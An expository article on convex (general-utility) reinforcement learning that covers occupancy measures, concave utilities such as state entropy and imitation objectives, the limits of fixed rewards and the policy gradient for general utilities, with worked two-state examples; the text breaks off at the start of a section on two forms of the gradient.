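# Convex reinforcement learning: general-utility objectives and policy gradient methods

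## Decision processes, occupancy measures and policy gradients

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error how to act. In the standard version, the agent receives a number, the reward, after every action and tries to maximise the total. Convex reinforcement learning allows a wider set of goals, such as exploring evenly or imitating a demonstrator. The agent maximises a concave function (roughly, one shaped like a dome) of how often it takes each action in each situation. Both versions model the environment as a Markov decision process.

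### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process has a finite set of states $S$ and a finite set of actions $A$. The transition probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the chance of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The process also has a reward function $r(s,a)$, a starting distribution $\rho$ over states, and a discount factor $\gamma \in [0,1)$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier states and actions.

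A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions: $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state. Running a policy produces a trajectory $s_0,a_0,s_1,a_1,\dots$, also known as an episode, and the policy's expected return is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

A reward $t$ steps away counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as a reward now, so if every reward lies between 0 and 1, the return cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$. One can also read $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the run ends after any given step.

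The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return of an agent that starts in $s$, takes $a$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. By the Bellman equation, $Q^\pi(s,a)$ equals $r(s,a)$ plus $\gamma$ times the expected action value at the next step. Many standard algorithms work by solving this equation.

### Counting visits

The return of a policy depends only on how often the policy visits each state-action pair, and how soon. The occupancy measure records exactly this:

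$$\lambda^\pi(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\ a_t=a\mid\pi).$$

The agent occupies one state-action pair at every step, so the entries of $\lambda^\pi$ sum to $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots=1/(1-\gamma)$. Multiplying by $1-\gamma$ gives the normalised form $d^\pi=(1-\gamma)\lambda^\pi$, which is a probability distribution. *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Zhang, Koppel and colleagues, 2020) uses $\lambda$, while *Reinforcement Learning via Fenchel-Rockafellar Duality* (Nachum and Dai, 2020) uses $d$, so formulas in the two conventions often differ only by a factor of $1-\gamma$.

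For example, suppose there are two states, 1 and 2, and two actions, "stay" and "move", that always succeed. The run starts in state 1 and $\gamma=0.8$. In state 1 the policy moves with probability 1/4, and in state 2 it always stays. The chance of still being in state 1 at time $t$ is $0.75^t$, so the discounted number of visits to state 1 is the sum of $(0.8\times0.75)^t=0.6^t$, which is $1/0.4=2.5$. The policy chooses "stay" on three quarters of those visits and "move" on one quarter. The total over all state-action pairs must be $1/(1-0.8)=5$, which leaves 2.5 for state 2.

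| State and action | $\lambda$ | $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1, stay | 1.875 | 0.375 |
| 1, move | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| 2, stay | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 2, move | 0 | 0 |

Not every table of non-negative numbers summing to 5 is possible here, because the agent has to get to a state before it can act there. The flow equation expresses this restriction. For every state $s'$,

$$\sum_a\lambda(s',a)=\rho(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\lambda(s,a).$$

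The left side is the number of discounted visits to $s'$. The right side is the probability of starting there plus the discounted inflow from all pairs that lead there. For state 2 in the example, the starting probability is 0 and the inflow is $0.8\times(0.625+2.5)=2.5$, which matches the left side.

### The set of possible occupancy measures

The flow equation is linear in $\lambda$, and so is the requirement that no entry be negative. Together they cut out a convex polytope: a bounded region with flat faces, the many-dimensional relative of a polygon, which contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Every policy has its occupancy measure in this region. The converse also holds, and one recovers the policy by asking what share of the visits to a state went to each action:

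$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\lambda(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\lambda(s,a')}.$$

Substituting the recovered policy into the flow equation shows why this works. It leaves one linear equation per state in the unknown state visits, and this system has exactly one solution because $\gamma<1$. The original $\lambda$ and the occupancy measure of the recovered policy both solve it, so they are the same. In a state with no visits, the formula gives 0/0 and any action probabilities can be used; Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, choose actions uniformly at random there.

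The corners of the polytope are the occupancy measures of the deterministic policies. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives a short proof, roughly as follows. Suppose a deterministic policy's occupancy measure were the average of two different occupancy measures. Neither could put weight on an action that the deterministic policy avoids, since a positive number and a non-negative one cannot average to zero. Both would then come from policies that take the same actions as the deterministic policy in every state they visit, so the two measures would be equal, a contradiction. Conversely, every corner is the unique optimum for some reward function. Every reward function has a deterministic optimal policy, so the corner must be that policy's occupancy measure.

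The two-state process has four deterministic policies, but its set of occupancy measures has only three corners, because the two policies that stay in state 1 forever differ only in state 2, which they never reach.

| Rule in state 1 | Rule in state 2 | λ(1, stay) | λ(1, move) | λ(2, stay) | λ(2, move) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay | either | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| move | stay | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| move | move | 0 | 2.78 | 0 | 2.22 |

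The polytope is therefore a triangle in a four-dimensional space. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) shows that, in general, the polytope lies in a subspace of dimension $|S|(|A|-1)$, which is 2 here.

The occupancy measure of the policy that moves with probability 1/4 lies on an edge of this triangle, since it equals 0.375 times the first row plus 0.625 times the second. Averaging the action probabilities of the two corresponding deterministic policies with the same weights gives a different policy, which moves with probability 0.625. To get the averaged occupancy measure, an agent can use a mixture policy, which draws one of the two deterministic policies at random with those weights before the episode and follows it throughout.

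### Standard reinforcement learning as a linear programme

Moving the expectation inside the sum in the definition of $J$ and collecting terms for each state-action pair gives

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}r(s,a)\,\lambda^\pi(s,a)=\langle r,\lambda^\pi\rangle.$$

The expected return is the inner product of the reward and the occupancy measure. If the agent in the example receives a reward of 1 for each step in state 2 and nothing in state 1, its return is 2.5. The returns at the three corners are 0, 4 and 2.22, so the best policy moves to state 2 immediately and stays there.

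Finding the best policy now means solving a linear programme, that is, maximising a linear function under linear constraints. Liu and Li (2026), in *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, write it as maximising $\langle r,\lambda\rangle$ over all $\lambda\ge0$ that satisfy the flow equation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the linear-programming approach to work by Manne in 1960 and d'Epenoux in 1963. Those early programmes also have a dual, in which the unknowns are the values of states instead of visits, and the two have the same optimum. A linear function on a polytope always reaches its maximum at some corner, which also shows that a fixed reward never requires a randomised policy.

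Convex reinforcement learning keeps this polytope and replaces $\langle r,\lambda\rangle$ with a concave utility $F(\lambda)$. A function $F$ is concave if, for any two points $x$ and $y$ and any weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

$$F(\alpha x+(1-\alpha)y)\ \ge\ \alpha F(x)+(1-\alpha)F(y),$$

so that its graph never dips below the straight line joining two of its points. A convex function satisfies the reverse inequality. The logarithm and $-x^2$ are concave, $x^2$ is convex, and a linear function is both. Since $-F$ is convex whenever $F$ is concave, maximising a concave utility is the same task as minimising a convex cost, which is how Zahavy and colleagues state it.

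Concavity matters because a differentiable concave function $F$ never rises above its tangents, so $F(y)\le F(x)+\langle\nabla F(x),y-x\rangle$. If no direction that stays inside the polytope leads uphill from $x$, the last term is never positive for any $y$ in the polytope, and no such $y$ has a higher value of $F$ than $x$. Every local maximum over the polytope is therefore a global maximum.

This holds when the variable is the occupancy measure but can fail when it is the policy. If the agent in the example instead earns 1 per step in state 1, still follows "stay" in state 2, and moves out of state 1 with probability $p$, the return is $1/(0.2+0.8p)$, which is 5 at $p=0$ and 1 at $p=1$. A concave function would be at least 3 at $p=0.5$, but the return there is about 1.67. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, prove that concavity can also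 fail under the softmax parameterisation, the most common way to describe a policy by unconstrained numbers.

### Policy gradients for a fixed reward

Solving the linear programme takes knowledge of $P$ and one variable for every state-action pair. An agent that only learns about its environment by acting in it, or that faces far too many states to list, needs something else. Policy gradient methods describe the policy by a vector of parameters $\theta$ (the weights of a neural network, for instance) and repeatedly take a small step uphill, $\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\nabla_\theta J(\theta)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The softmax policy has one parameter per state-action pair and sets

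$$\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp(\theta_{s,a})}{\sum_{a'}\exp(\theta_{s,a'})}.$$

The probabilities are positive and sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the agent can take gradient steps without worrying about constraints.

The difficulty is that $\theta$ affects which trajectories occur, through dynamics the agent doesn't know. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) sets out the standard way around this. Write $p_\theta(\tau)$ for the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ and $R(\tau)$ for its discounted return, so that $J(\theta)$ is the sum of $p_\theta(\tau)R(\tau)$ over trajectories. The identity $\nabla p_\theta=p_\theta\nabla\log p_\theta$ turns the gradient of that sum back into an expectation, which the agent can estimate from samples:

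$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

The probability of a trajectory is a product of the starting probability, the action probabilities and the transition probabilities, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. Only the action probabilities depend on $\theta$, so the other terms have zero gradient. This leaves $\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\tau)=\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$, which can be computed without knowing the transition probabilities $P$.

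One more simplification is available. The expected value of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ under the policy itself is zero, because the action probabilities always sum to 1. Rewards that came before time $t$ therefore contribute nothing, on average, to the term for $a_t$. Let $G_t$ be the discounted return counted from time $t$ onward. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives the resulting estimator for $M$ episodes:

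$$\widehat g=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_t\gamma^t\,G_t^{(i)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big(a_t^{(i)}\mid s_t^{(i)}\big).$$

This is REINFORCE, which goes back to *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992). It makes actions more likely in proportion to the return that followed them. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its expected value equals the true gradient, though the estimate from any single batch may be far from it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* omits the factor $\gamma^t$ from the formula, which gives late steps more weight and does not, in general, yield the exact gradient of the discounted return. If the process runs forever and the agent cuts each episode off after $K$ steps, Zhang and colleagues put the resulting error at order $\gamma^K/(1-\gamma)$, which shrinks quickly as $K$ grows.

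Given the current state and action, the average of $G_t$ is just the action value. Substituting it gives the policy gradient theorem of Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\sum_{s,a}\lambda^{\pi_\theta}(s,a)\;Q^{\pi_\theta}(s,a)\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

The occupancy measure is a weight in this formula. It also depends on $\theta$, but the formula doesn't include its derivative because $Q$ already accounts for how the current action affects future visits. This argument requires the return to be a sum of fixed rewards, and a nonlinear utility is not such a sum.

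For a softmax policy, the derivative with respect to $\theta_{s,a}$ is the number of discounted visits to $s$, times $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$, times the advantage of $a$. The advantage is how much better $a$ is than the policy's average action in that state. In the example with reward 1 per step in state 2 and a 1/4 chance of moving, moving from state 1 is worth $0.8\times5=4$ and staying is worth $0.8\times2.5=2$, while the policy's average is 2.5. The advantage of moving is therefore 1.5. With 2.5 discounted visits to state 1, the derivative for "move" is $2.5\times0.25\times1.5\approx0.94$, and the derivative for "stay" is the negative of this. A gradient step therefore makes moving more likely.

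### When a small gradient means a good policy

Gradient ascent slows down where the gradient is small, and convergence theorems often guarantee only a small gradient. A parameter vector is ε-stationary if $\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\|\le\varepsilon$. A policy is ε-optimal if its return, or its utility in the general case, is within ε of the best possible. *Sample Complexity of Policy Gradient Finding Second-Order Stationary Points* (2020) notes that a stationary point of a non-concave objective may be a maximum, a minimum or a saddle point, where the objective increases in some directions and decreases in others.

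Even in the two-state process, a nearly stationary policy can be far from optimal. Suppose the softmax policy moves out of state 1 with probability 0.001, with the rule in state 2 still fixed at "stay". The gradient with respect to the parameters of state 1 has norm about 0.03, so the policy is 0.03-stationary. Its return is about 0.02, while the best possible return is 4. The gradient is small because the agent almost never tries the better action.

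Agarwal and colleagues give a much more extreme example, a chain of $H+2$ states with four actions in which only the far end gives a reward. They use the action probabilities themselves as parameters and set $\gamma=H/(H+1)$. If every action has positive probability but the correct one has probability below 1/4 in every state, then for large enough $H$ the gradient norm is at most $(1/3)^{H/4}$, while the policy falls short of the best return by roughly $H/8$ or more. With $H=600$, the gradient norm is below $10^{-71}$ and the shortfall is at least about 75. These are exact gradients, so collecting more data would not help. The gradient is tiny because the policy hardly ever reaches the end of the chain. They also show that a small gradient does imply a nearly optimal policy if the starting distribution gives enough weight to the states that an optimal policy visits.

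Good coverage doesn't guarantee fast convergence, though. Agarwal and colleagues proved that softmax gradient ascent eventually reaches the optimum if every state has a positive starting probability, but they didn't prove a rate and conjectured that it could be exponentially slow. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) confirmed this in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* by constructing processes on which the method needs on the order of $\frac1\eta|S|^{2^{\Omega(1/(1-\gamma))}}$ steps, where Ω means "at least a constant times", even with exact gradients and a favourable starting point.

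An agent that has to estimate its gradients also needs data. Sample complexity is the number of trajectories an algorithm needs to reach accuracy ε. For REINFORCE, *Momentum-Based Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) derives a sample complexity of order $\varepsilon^{-4}$ from the general theory of stochastic gradient methods. Roughly, this is because the agent needs about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ steps, and about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ trajectories per step to average the noise down to size ε. Halving ε then multiplies the number of trajectories by 16. The result is an ε-stationary point, which is not necessarily an ε-optimal policy.

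## Objectives that are not a sum of rewards

In convex reinforcement learning, the agent looks for a policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ F(\lambda^\pi).$$

where the utility $F$ is concave. Many utilities are easier to write with the normalised measure $d$, or with the state distribution $d(s)=\sum_a d(s,a)$, which is the share of discounted time that the agent spends in state $s$. Both are linear in $\lambda$, so a utility that is concave in either of them is also concave in $\lambda$.

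Some papers use fixed-length episodes instead of discounting. In *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026), the agent acts for $H$ steps, and the objective is the sum of $H$ concave functions, one applied to the visit probabilities at each step.

### Origins and names

Researchers studied objectives of this kind long before the name "convex reinforcement learning" existed. Derman and Klein studied decision processes with constraints in 1965. In 1989 Filar, Kallenberg and Lee subtracted a penalty for the variance of the rewards and formulated the problem as a nonlinear programme over state-action frequencies. Much of the recent work in machine learning follows *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2019), which solves a sequence of standard reinforcement learning problems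 to find the policy that spreads its visits most evenly over the states. A year later Zhang and colleagues gave a policy gradient method for general concave utilities.

Papers use different names for this problem. Zahavy and colleagues call it a convex MDP because they minimise a convex cost $f=-F$, while Lin and colleagues call it concave utility reinforcement learning. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022) uses "convex" mainly to distinguish these objectives from linear ones, and applies the term even to some functions that are neither convex nor concave. *Towards Scalable General Utility Reinforcement Learning* (Barakat, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses "general utilities" instead because many objectives of practical interest are not concave.

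### The main utilities

| Purpose | Utility to maximise |
|---|---|
| Visit all states evenly | $-\sum_s d(s)\log d(s)$ |
| Imitate an expert (distance) | $-\lVert d-d_E\rVert$ |
| Imitate an expert (KL divergence) | $-\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\log\frac{d(s,a)}{d_E(s,a)}$ |
| Earn reward while limiting a cost | $\langle r,\lambda\rangle-\beta\,p(\langle c,\lambda\rangle-C)$ |
| Meet several requirements at once | $-\operatorname{dist}(d,\mathcal K)$ |
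| Cover a space of features | $\sigma_{\min}\big(\sum_{s,a}\lambda(s,a)\,\phi(s,a)\phi(s,a)^\top\big)$ |

The first utility is the entropy of the state distribution. It is 0 if the agent spends all its time in one state and largest if it divides its time equally among the states. Zhang and colleagues suggest it for an agent that has no reward yet and should explore quickly. Entropy is concave because it is a sum of terms $-x\log x$, whose second derivative, $-1/x$, is negative. In the two-state process from the previous section, the policy that moves with probability 1/4 spends half its discounted time in each state, so its entropy is $\log 2\approx0.693$, the maximum for two states. The occupancy measures at the three corners have entropies of 0, 0.500 and 0.687. The slope of $-x\log x$ becomes infinite at $x=0$, which causes problems for gradient methods, so Lin and colleagues add a small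 constant $\tau$ to every frequency.

State entropy differs from action entropy, which many standard algorithms add to the reward as a bonus for choosing actions unpredictably. In the two-state process, the policy with the highest action entropy chooses "stay" and "move" with equal probability in both states. It spends 60% of its discounted time in state 1, which gives a state entropy of 0.673. The deterministic policy that moves at every step has a higher state entropy, 0.687.

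For imitation, $d_E$ is the expert's occupancy measure, which the agent estimates from demonstrations. Any norm is convex by the triangle inequality, so the negative distance between $d$ and $d_E$ is concave. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Its negative is also concave, because it equals the entropy of $d$ plus the linear term $\sum d\log d_E$. The linear term acts like a reward for going where the expert goes, and it is minus infinity if the agent visits a pair that the expert never visits. Zhang and colleagues compare only the state distributions, so their agent has to match the expert's states but not its actions. Barakat and colleagues add the divergence to an ordinary reward as a penalty.

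In a constrained problem, the agent maximises the return $\langle r,\lambda\rangle$ over policies whose expected cost $\langle c,\lambda\rangle$ is at most $C$. The constraint is linear, so the problem is still a linear programme, but it cuts off part of the polytope and can create new corners that correspond to randomised policies. Suppose state 2 gives a reward of 1 per step and the agent may make at most 2.5 discounted visits there. The deterministic policies within the limit have returns of 0 and 2.22, while a policy that moves with probability 1/4 has a return of 2.5.

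The utility in the table replaces the strict limit with a penalty, where $p$ is a convex function and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. The utility is concave because the penalty is a convex function of a linear function, which is convex, and it is subtracted. With a penalty, the optimum may slightly violate the limit. In the same example, a squared penalty on the excess gives an optimum of $2.5+1/(2\beta)$ visits, which is 3 for $\beta=1$ and 2.55 for $\beta=10$. Lin and colleagues put squared penalties on the visits to each state, with an upper and a lower limit, to represent safety or resource requirements.

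The negative distance from the occupancy measure $d$ to a convex set $\mathcal K$ is a useful utility when there are many requirements and any policy that meets them all will do. It is 0 exactly when $d$ lies in $\mathcal K$. It is concave because, for any two occupancy measures, the average of their nearest points in $\mathcal K$ also lies in $\mathcal K$, so the average of the two measures is no further from $\mathcal K$ than the two measures are on average.

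The last utility in the table, from Zhang and colleagues, is for environments in which a vector of features $\phi(s,a)$ describes each state-action pair. For a direction $u$ of length 1, the sum $\sum\lambda(s,a)\,(u^\top\phi(s,a))^2$ measures how far the visited features extend in that direction. The smallest eigenvalue is the minimum of this sum over all directions, so increasing it means exploring the most neglected direction. Each sum is linear in $\lambda$, so their minimum is concave. If every pair has its own feature, the smallest eigenvalue is the number of visits to the least-visited pair.

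### Why a fixed reward is not enough

For some utilities, there is a reward function that leads to the same behaviour. The logarithm of a positive return, for example, has the same optimal policies as the return itself. Other utilities have no such reward function, and an example with one state and two actions is enough to prove this.

Let $p$ be the probability of taking action 1, so that $d=(p,\,1-p)$, and let the utility be the entropy

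$$F(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p).$$

This function is strictly concave and has the same value at $p$ and $1-p$. If $p\ne 1/2$, then 1/2 is the midpoint of $p$ and $1-p$, so strict concavity implies $F(1/2) > F(p)$. The only optimal policy therefore takes each action with probability 1/2. Lin and colleagues use the same example, with the constant $\tau$ added, to prove that the only optimum of a concave utility can be a randomised policy.

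Now give the actions fixed rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$. The return is

$$\frac{p\,r_1+(1-p)\,r_2}{1-\gamma},$$

which is a straight line in $p$. If $r_1>r_2$, the only optimum is $p=1$. If $r_1<r_2$, it is $p=0$. If the two are equal, every policy is optimal. No fixed reward makes $p=1/2$ the only optimum. Zahavy and colleagues prove the general statement that, for some processes and utilities, no fixed reward has the same set of optimal occupancy measures as the utility. Their argument is that every reward has a deterministic optimal policy, while entropy may have none.

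Equal rewards do make $p=1/2$ an optimal policy, and a similar result holds in general. If $\lambda^*$ maximises a differentiable concave utility $F$, moving from it towards any other point in the polytope cannot increase $F$, so $\langle\nabla F(\lambda^*),\lambda-\lambda^*\rangle\le0$ for every $\lambda$ in the polytope. Therefore $\lambda^*$ also maximises the return for the fixed reward $\nabla F(\lambda^*)$, the pseudo-reward at the optimum. But other policies may maximise that return too. In the example, always taking action 1 is also optimal under equal rewards but gives an entropy of 0, so knowing the right reward is not enough to determine the right policy.

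A linear function on a polytope always has a maximum at a corner, but a concave function can have its maximum anywhere in the polytope. The optimal policy may therefore have to be random. It never needs memory if the utility depends only on $\lambda$, because the formula from the previous section turns any occupancy measure into a policy that depends only on the current state. A mixture policy that picks one action at random before each episode also has $d=(1/2,1/2)$, but each episode then contains only one action, which matters if the utility applies to single episodes.

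### Why the Bellman equation fails

The Bellman equation works because each visit to a state-action pair adds a fixed amount to the objective, whatever the agent does at other times. Under a nonlinear utility, that amount depends on all the other visits. For example, if the utility is the entropy of the agent's state visits, an extra visit raises it when the state is rare and lowers it when the state is common. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the value function is not well defined for a general utility, so methods that estimate it do not apply.

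The two-state process shows what goes wrong. Let $p$ be the probability of moving out of state 1 and $q$ the probability of moving out of state 2, and let the utility be state entropy. The optimum is 2.5 discounted visits to each state. If the run starts in state 1, the flow equation for state 1 becomes

$$2.5=1+0.8\times2.5\,(1-p)+0.8\times2.5\,q,$$

which simplifies to $p-q=1/4$. If the run starts in state 2, the same calculation gives $q-p=1/4$. No policy satisfies both, so the best way to act depends on where the run began. The policy that moves out of state 1 with probability 1/4 and then stays in state 2 has the highest possible entropy from state 1 and the lowest possible, 0, from state 2.

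With a fixed reward, by contrast, some policy is optimal from every starting state, and value iteration relies on this. It stores one number per state, the best return obtainable from there, and updates the numbers with the Bellman equation until they converge. The agent then takes the highest-valued action in each state. Q-learning estimates action values from experience and chooses actions the same way. With state entropy, a state has no single best continuation whose value these methods could store. Always choosing the highest-valued action also gives a deterministic policy, which may be far from optimal.

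Updating the reward as the policy changes is not enough to solve the problem. In the example with one state, the pseudo-rewards of the two actions are $-\log p-1$ and $-\log(1-p)-1$. At $p=0.9$ they are about $-0.89$ and $1.30$, so an agent that maximises the return under these rewards switches entirely to action 2. The pseudo-reward of action 1 then becomes larger, and the agent switches back. It alternates forever between the two worst policies, although the average of their occupancy measures is the optimum. Algorithms based on a game between a policy and a reward use this fact.

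### Which tasks an objective can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked more broadly which tasks a designer can express with a Markov reward, which depends only on the current step. In the simplest version, a task is a set of acceptable deterministic policies. A reward function expresses the task if all the acceptable policies have the same return from the starting state and every other deterministic policy has a lower one. They also considered tasks that rank policies and tasks that rank trajectories. For all three types, they found examples that no Markov reward can express.

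One example from Abel and colleagues has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are those that take different actions in the two states. If a reward made both of these policies optimal, both actions would be optimal in each state, so the two unacceptable policies, which take the same action everywhere, would be optimal too. In another example, an agent on a grid may go in any direction as long as it always goes in the same one. Abel and colleagues also devised an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that there is none, and applied it to random tasks in small processes, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the tasks were impossible to express with a reward, and the share of such tasks grew as the acceptable policies became less alike.

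*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that a simple change to the definition of a state resolves the counterexample. For instance, if the state also records what the agent last did in the other state, a reward can favour a different action.

A concave utility can express the two-state task without changing the states, provided that every policy visits both of them. The four deterministic policies then have different occupancy measures, each at a corner of the polytope. Let $\mathcal K$ be the line segment between the two acceptable corners, and let the utility be the negative distance to $\mathcal K$. The acceptable policies have utility 0, and the other two have negative utility because a corner never lies between two other points of the polytope. The same construction works for any set of acceptable deterministic policies, as long as no unacceptable policy shares an occupancy measure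 with an acceptable one. The designer must know the environment well enough to calculate the acceptable occupancy measures.

This utility also makes every point on the segment optimal. If two points maximize a concave utility, all points between them do too, because concavity gives those points at least as much utility. A concave utility therefore cannot express the objective "always take action 1 or always take action 2, but do not mix them".

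Other tasks cannot be expressed by any function of the occupancy measure, concave or not. Abel and colleagues give an example in which an acceptable and an unacceptable policy differ only in a state that the agent never reaches, so they have the same occupancy measure. If policies have memory, the occupancy measure can also fail to capture the order of events. In the process with one state, suppose one agent chooses every action by tossing a fair coin, while another tosses the coin only for its first action and then alternates. Both have $d=(1/2,1/2)$, but the second never takes the same action twice in a row.

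Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of stating an objective by the policy rankings each can produce. These formalisms include arbitrary functions of the occupancy measure, logical formulas about the whole trajectory, and "reward machines", which change the reward function according to what has happened so far. Subramani and colleagues argue that no formalism is both more expressive than all the others and easy to optimise. Requiring the utility to be concave makes optimisation easier but gives up some expressive power.

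### Utilities that are not concave

Penalising the variance of the rewards, as Filar, Kallenberg and Lee did, is a natural way to express caution, but it does not give a concave utility. If the variance is taken over all discounted steps, it equals $\sum d\,r^2-\langle r,d\rangle^2$, so the utility is

$$\langle r,d\rangle-\beta\Big(\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,r(s,a)^2-\langle r,d\rangle^2\Big).$$

The utility is convex because the squared return has a positive sign. In the two-state process with a reward of 1 per step in state 2 and $\beta=2$, the utility is $2x^2-x$, where $x$ is the share of discounted time in state 2. Staying in state 1 forever gives $x=0$ and a utility of 0, and any small increase in $x$ lowers the utility. The best policy moves to state 2 immediately and stays there, which gives $x=0.8$ and a utility of 0.48. An agent that starts at $x=0$ and only makes small improvements would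 never find this policy.

Whether an objective gives a convex problem can depend on whether it is minimised or maximised. DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need") trains several policies, called skills, to visit different states, so that an observer can tell from the states which skill is running. Zahavy and colleagues show that its main objective is the average KL divergence between each skill's state distribution and the average distribution over all skills. DIAYN maximises this convex function, so its problem is not convex. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) minimises the same function, with the agent and the expert in place of the skills, which makes it a case of convex reinforcement learning.

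Barakat and colleagues give further examples of nonconcave utilities, including risk measures based on cumulative prospect theory, a theory of how people make risky choices. Its S-shaped utility curves are concave in one part and convex in another. Barakat and colleagues also mention applications in robotics, finance, traffic control and supply chains, but only in general terms, and they leave experiments on them to future work.

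## The policy gradient for a general utility

The Bellman equation fails for a nonlinear utility, but gradient ascent requires only the derivative of $F(\lambda^{\pi_\theta})$ with respect to the policy parameters $\theta$. The ordinary policy gradient for a fixed reward is enough to compute this derivative. The method works for any differentiable utility, concave or not.

### The chain rule

A change in one parameter $\theta_i$ changes the number of visits to many state-action pairs, and each of these changes affects the utility. The chain rule adds up the effects:

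$$\frac{\partial F(\lambda^{\pi_\theta})}{\partial\theta_i}=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\partial F}{\partial\lambda(s,a)}\,\frac{\partial\lambda^{\pi_\theta}(s,a)}{\partial\theta_i}.$$

The derivatives of $\lambda$ form a matrix, the Jacobian $\nabla_\theta\lambda$, with one row per state-action pair and one column per parameter. With 10,000 pairs and a million parameters, it has 10 billion entries. Fortunately, the agent never has to compute it. The return for a fixed reward $r$ is $\langle r,\lambda^{\pi_\theta}\rangle$, so its gradient is $[\nabla_\theta\lambda^{\pi_\theta}]^\top r$. The ordinary policy gradient therefore already gives the product of the Jacobian with any fixed vector. Choosing the pseudo-reward as that vector gives

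$$\nabla_\theta F(\lambda^{\pi_\theta})=[\nabla_\theta\lambda^{\pi_\theta}]^\top\nabla F(\lambda^{\pi_\theta})=\nabla_\theta\langle r,\lambda^{\pi_\theta}\rangle\Big|_{r=\nabla F(\lambda^{\pi_\theta})}.$$

This is the policy gradient theorem for general utilities, in the form given in *On the Convergence and Sample Efficiency of Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient Method* (Zhang, Ni and colleagues, 2021), which calls $r$ the "quasi-reward". An earlier method by Zhang, Koppel and colleagues (2020) required solving a saddle-point problem for each gradient.

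The vertical bar means that the agent computes $r$ at the current policy and then treats it as a constant. The pseudo-reward depends on $\theta$, but differentiating it too would give the wrong answer. Suppose the utility is $-x^2$ for a single number $x$. The pseudo-reward is $-2x$, and differentiating $r\cdot x$ with $r$ held fixed gives the correct derivative, $-2x$. Differentiating the whole product $-2x\cdot x$ gives $-4x$. A programmer who uses automatic differentiation therefore has to block the gradient through the pseudo-reward.

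Adding the same constant to every pseudo-reward makes no difference to the gradient, because the entries of $\lambda$ sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$ under every policy.

### An example with two actions

Take the process with one state and two actions, and let the utility be the entropy of the actions. For simplicity, set $\gamma=0$, so that an episode is a single action and $\lambda=d$. The policy chooses action 1 with probability 0.8 and action 2 with probability 0.2. The pseudo-rewards are

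$$r_1=-\log 0.8-1\approx-0.777,\qquad r_2=-\log 0.2-1\approx0.609.$$

The rarer action has the higher pseudo-reward. For a softmax policy, the derivative of $\log\pi_\theta$ with respect to $\theta_1$ is $1-0.8=0.2$ if the agent takes action 1 and $-0.8$ if it takes action 2. Weighting each case by its probability gives

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial\theta_1}=0.8\times(-0.777)\times0.2+0.2\times0.609\times(-0.8)\approx-0.222.$$

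Direct differentiation gives the same result. The slope of the entropy with respect to the probability $p$ of action 1 is $\log\frac{1-p}{p}\approx-1.386$, the slope of $p$ with respect to $\theta_1$ is $p(1-p)=0.16$, and their product is $-0.222$.

The derivative for $\theta_2$ is $+0.222$. A gradient step of size 1 lowers the probability of action 1 from 0.8 to about 0.72 and raises the entropy from 0.500 to 0.593. Taking a small step before recomputing the pseudo-reward avoids the endless switching between actions caused by fully maximising the return each time.

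### Two forms of the gradient

Zhang, Ni and colleagues write the gradient as an expectation over trajectories:

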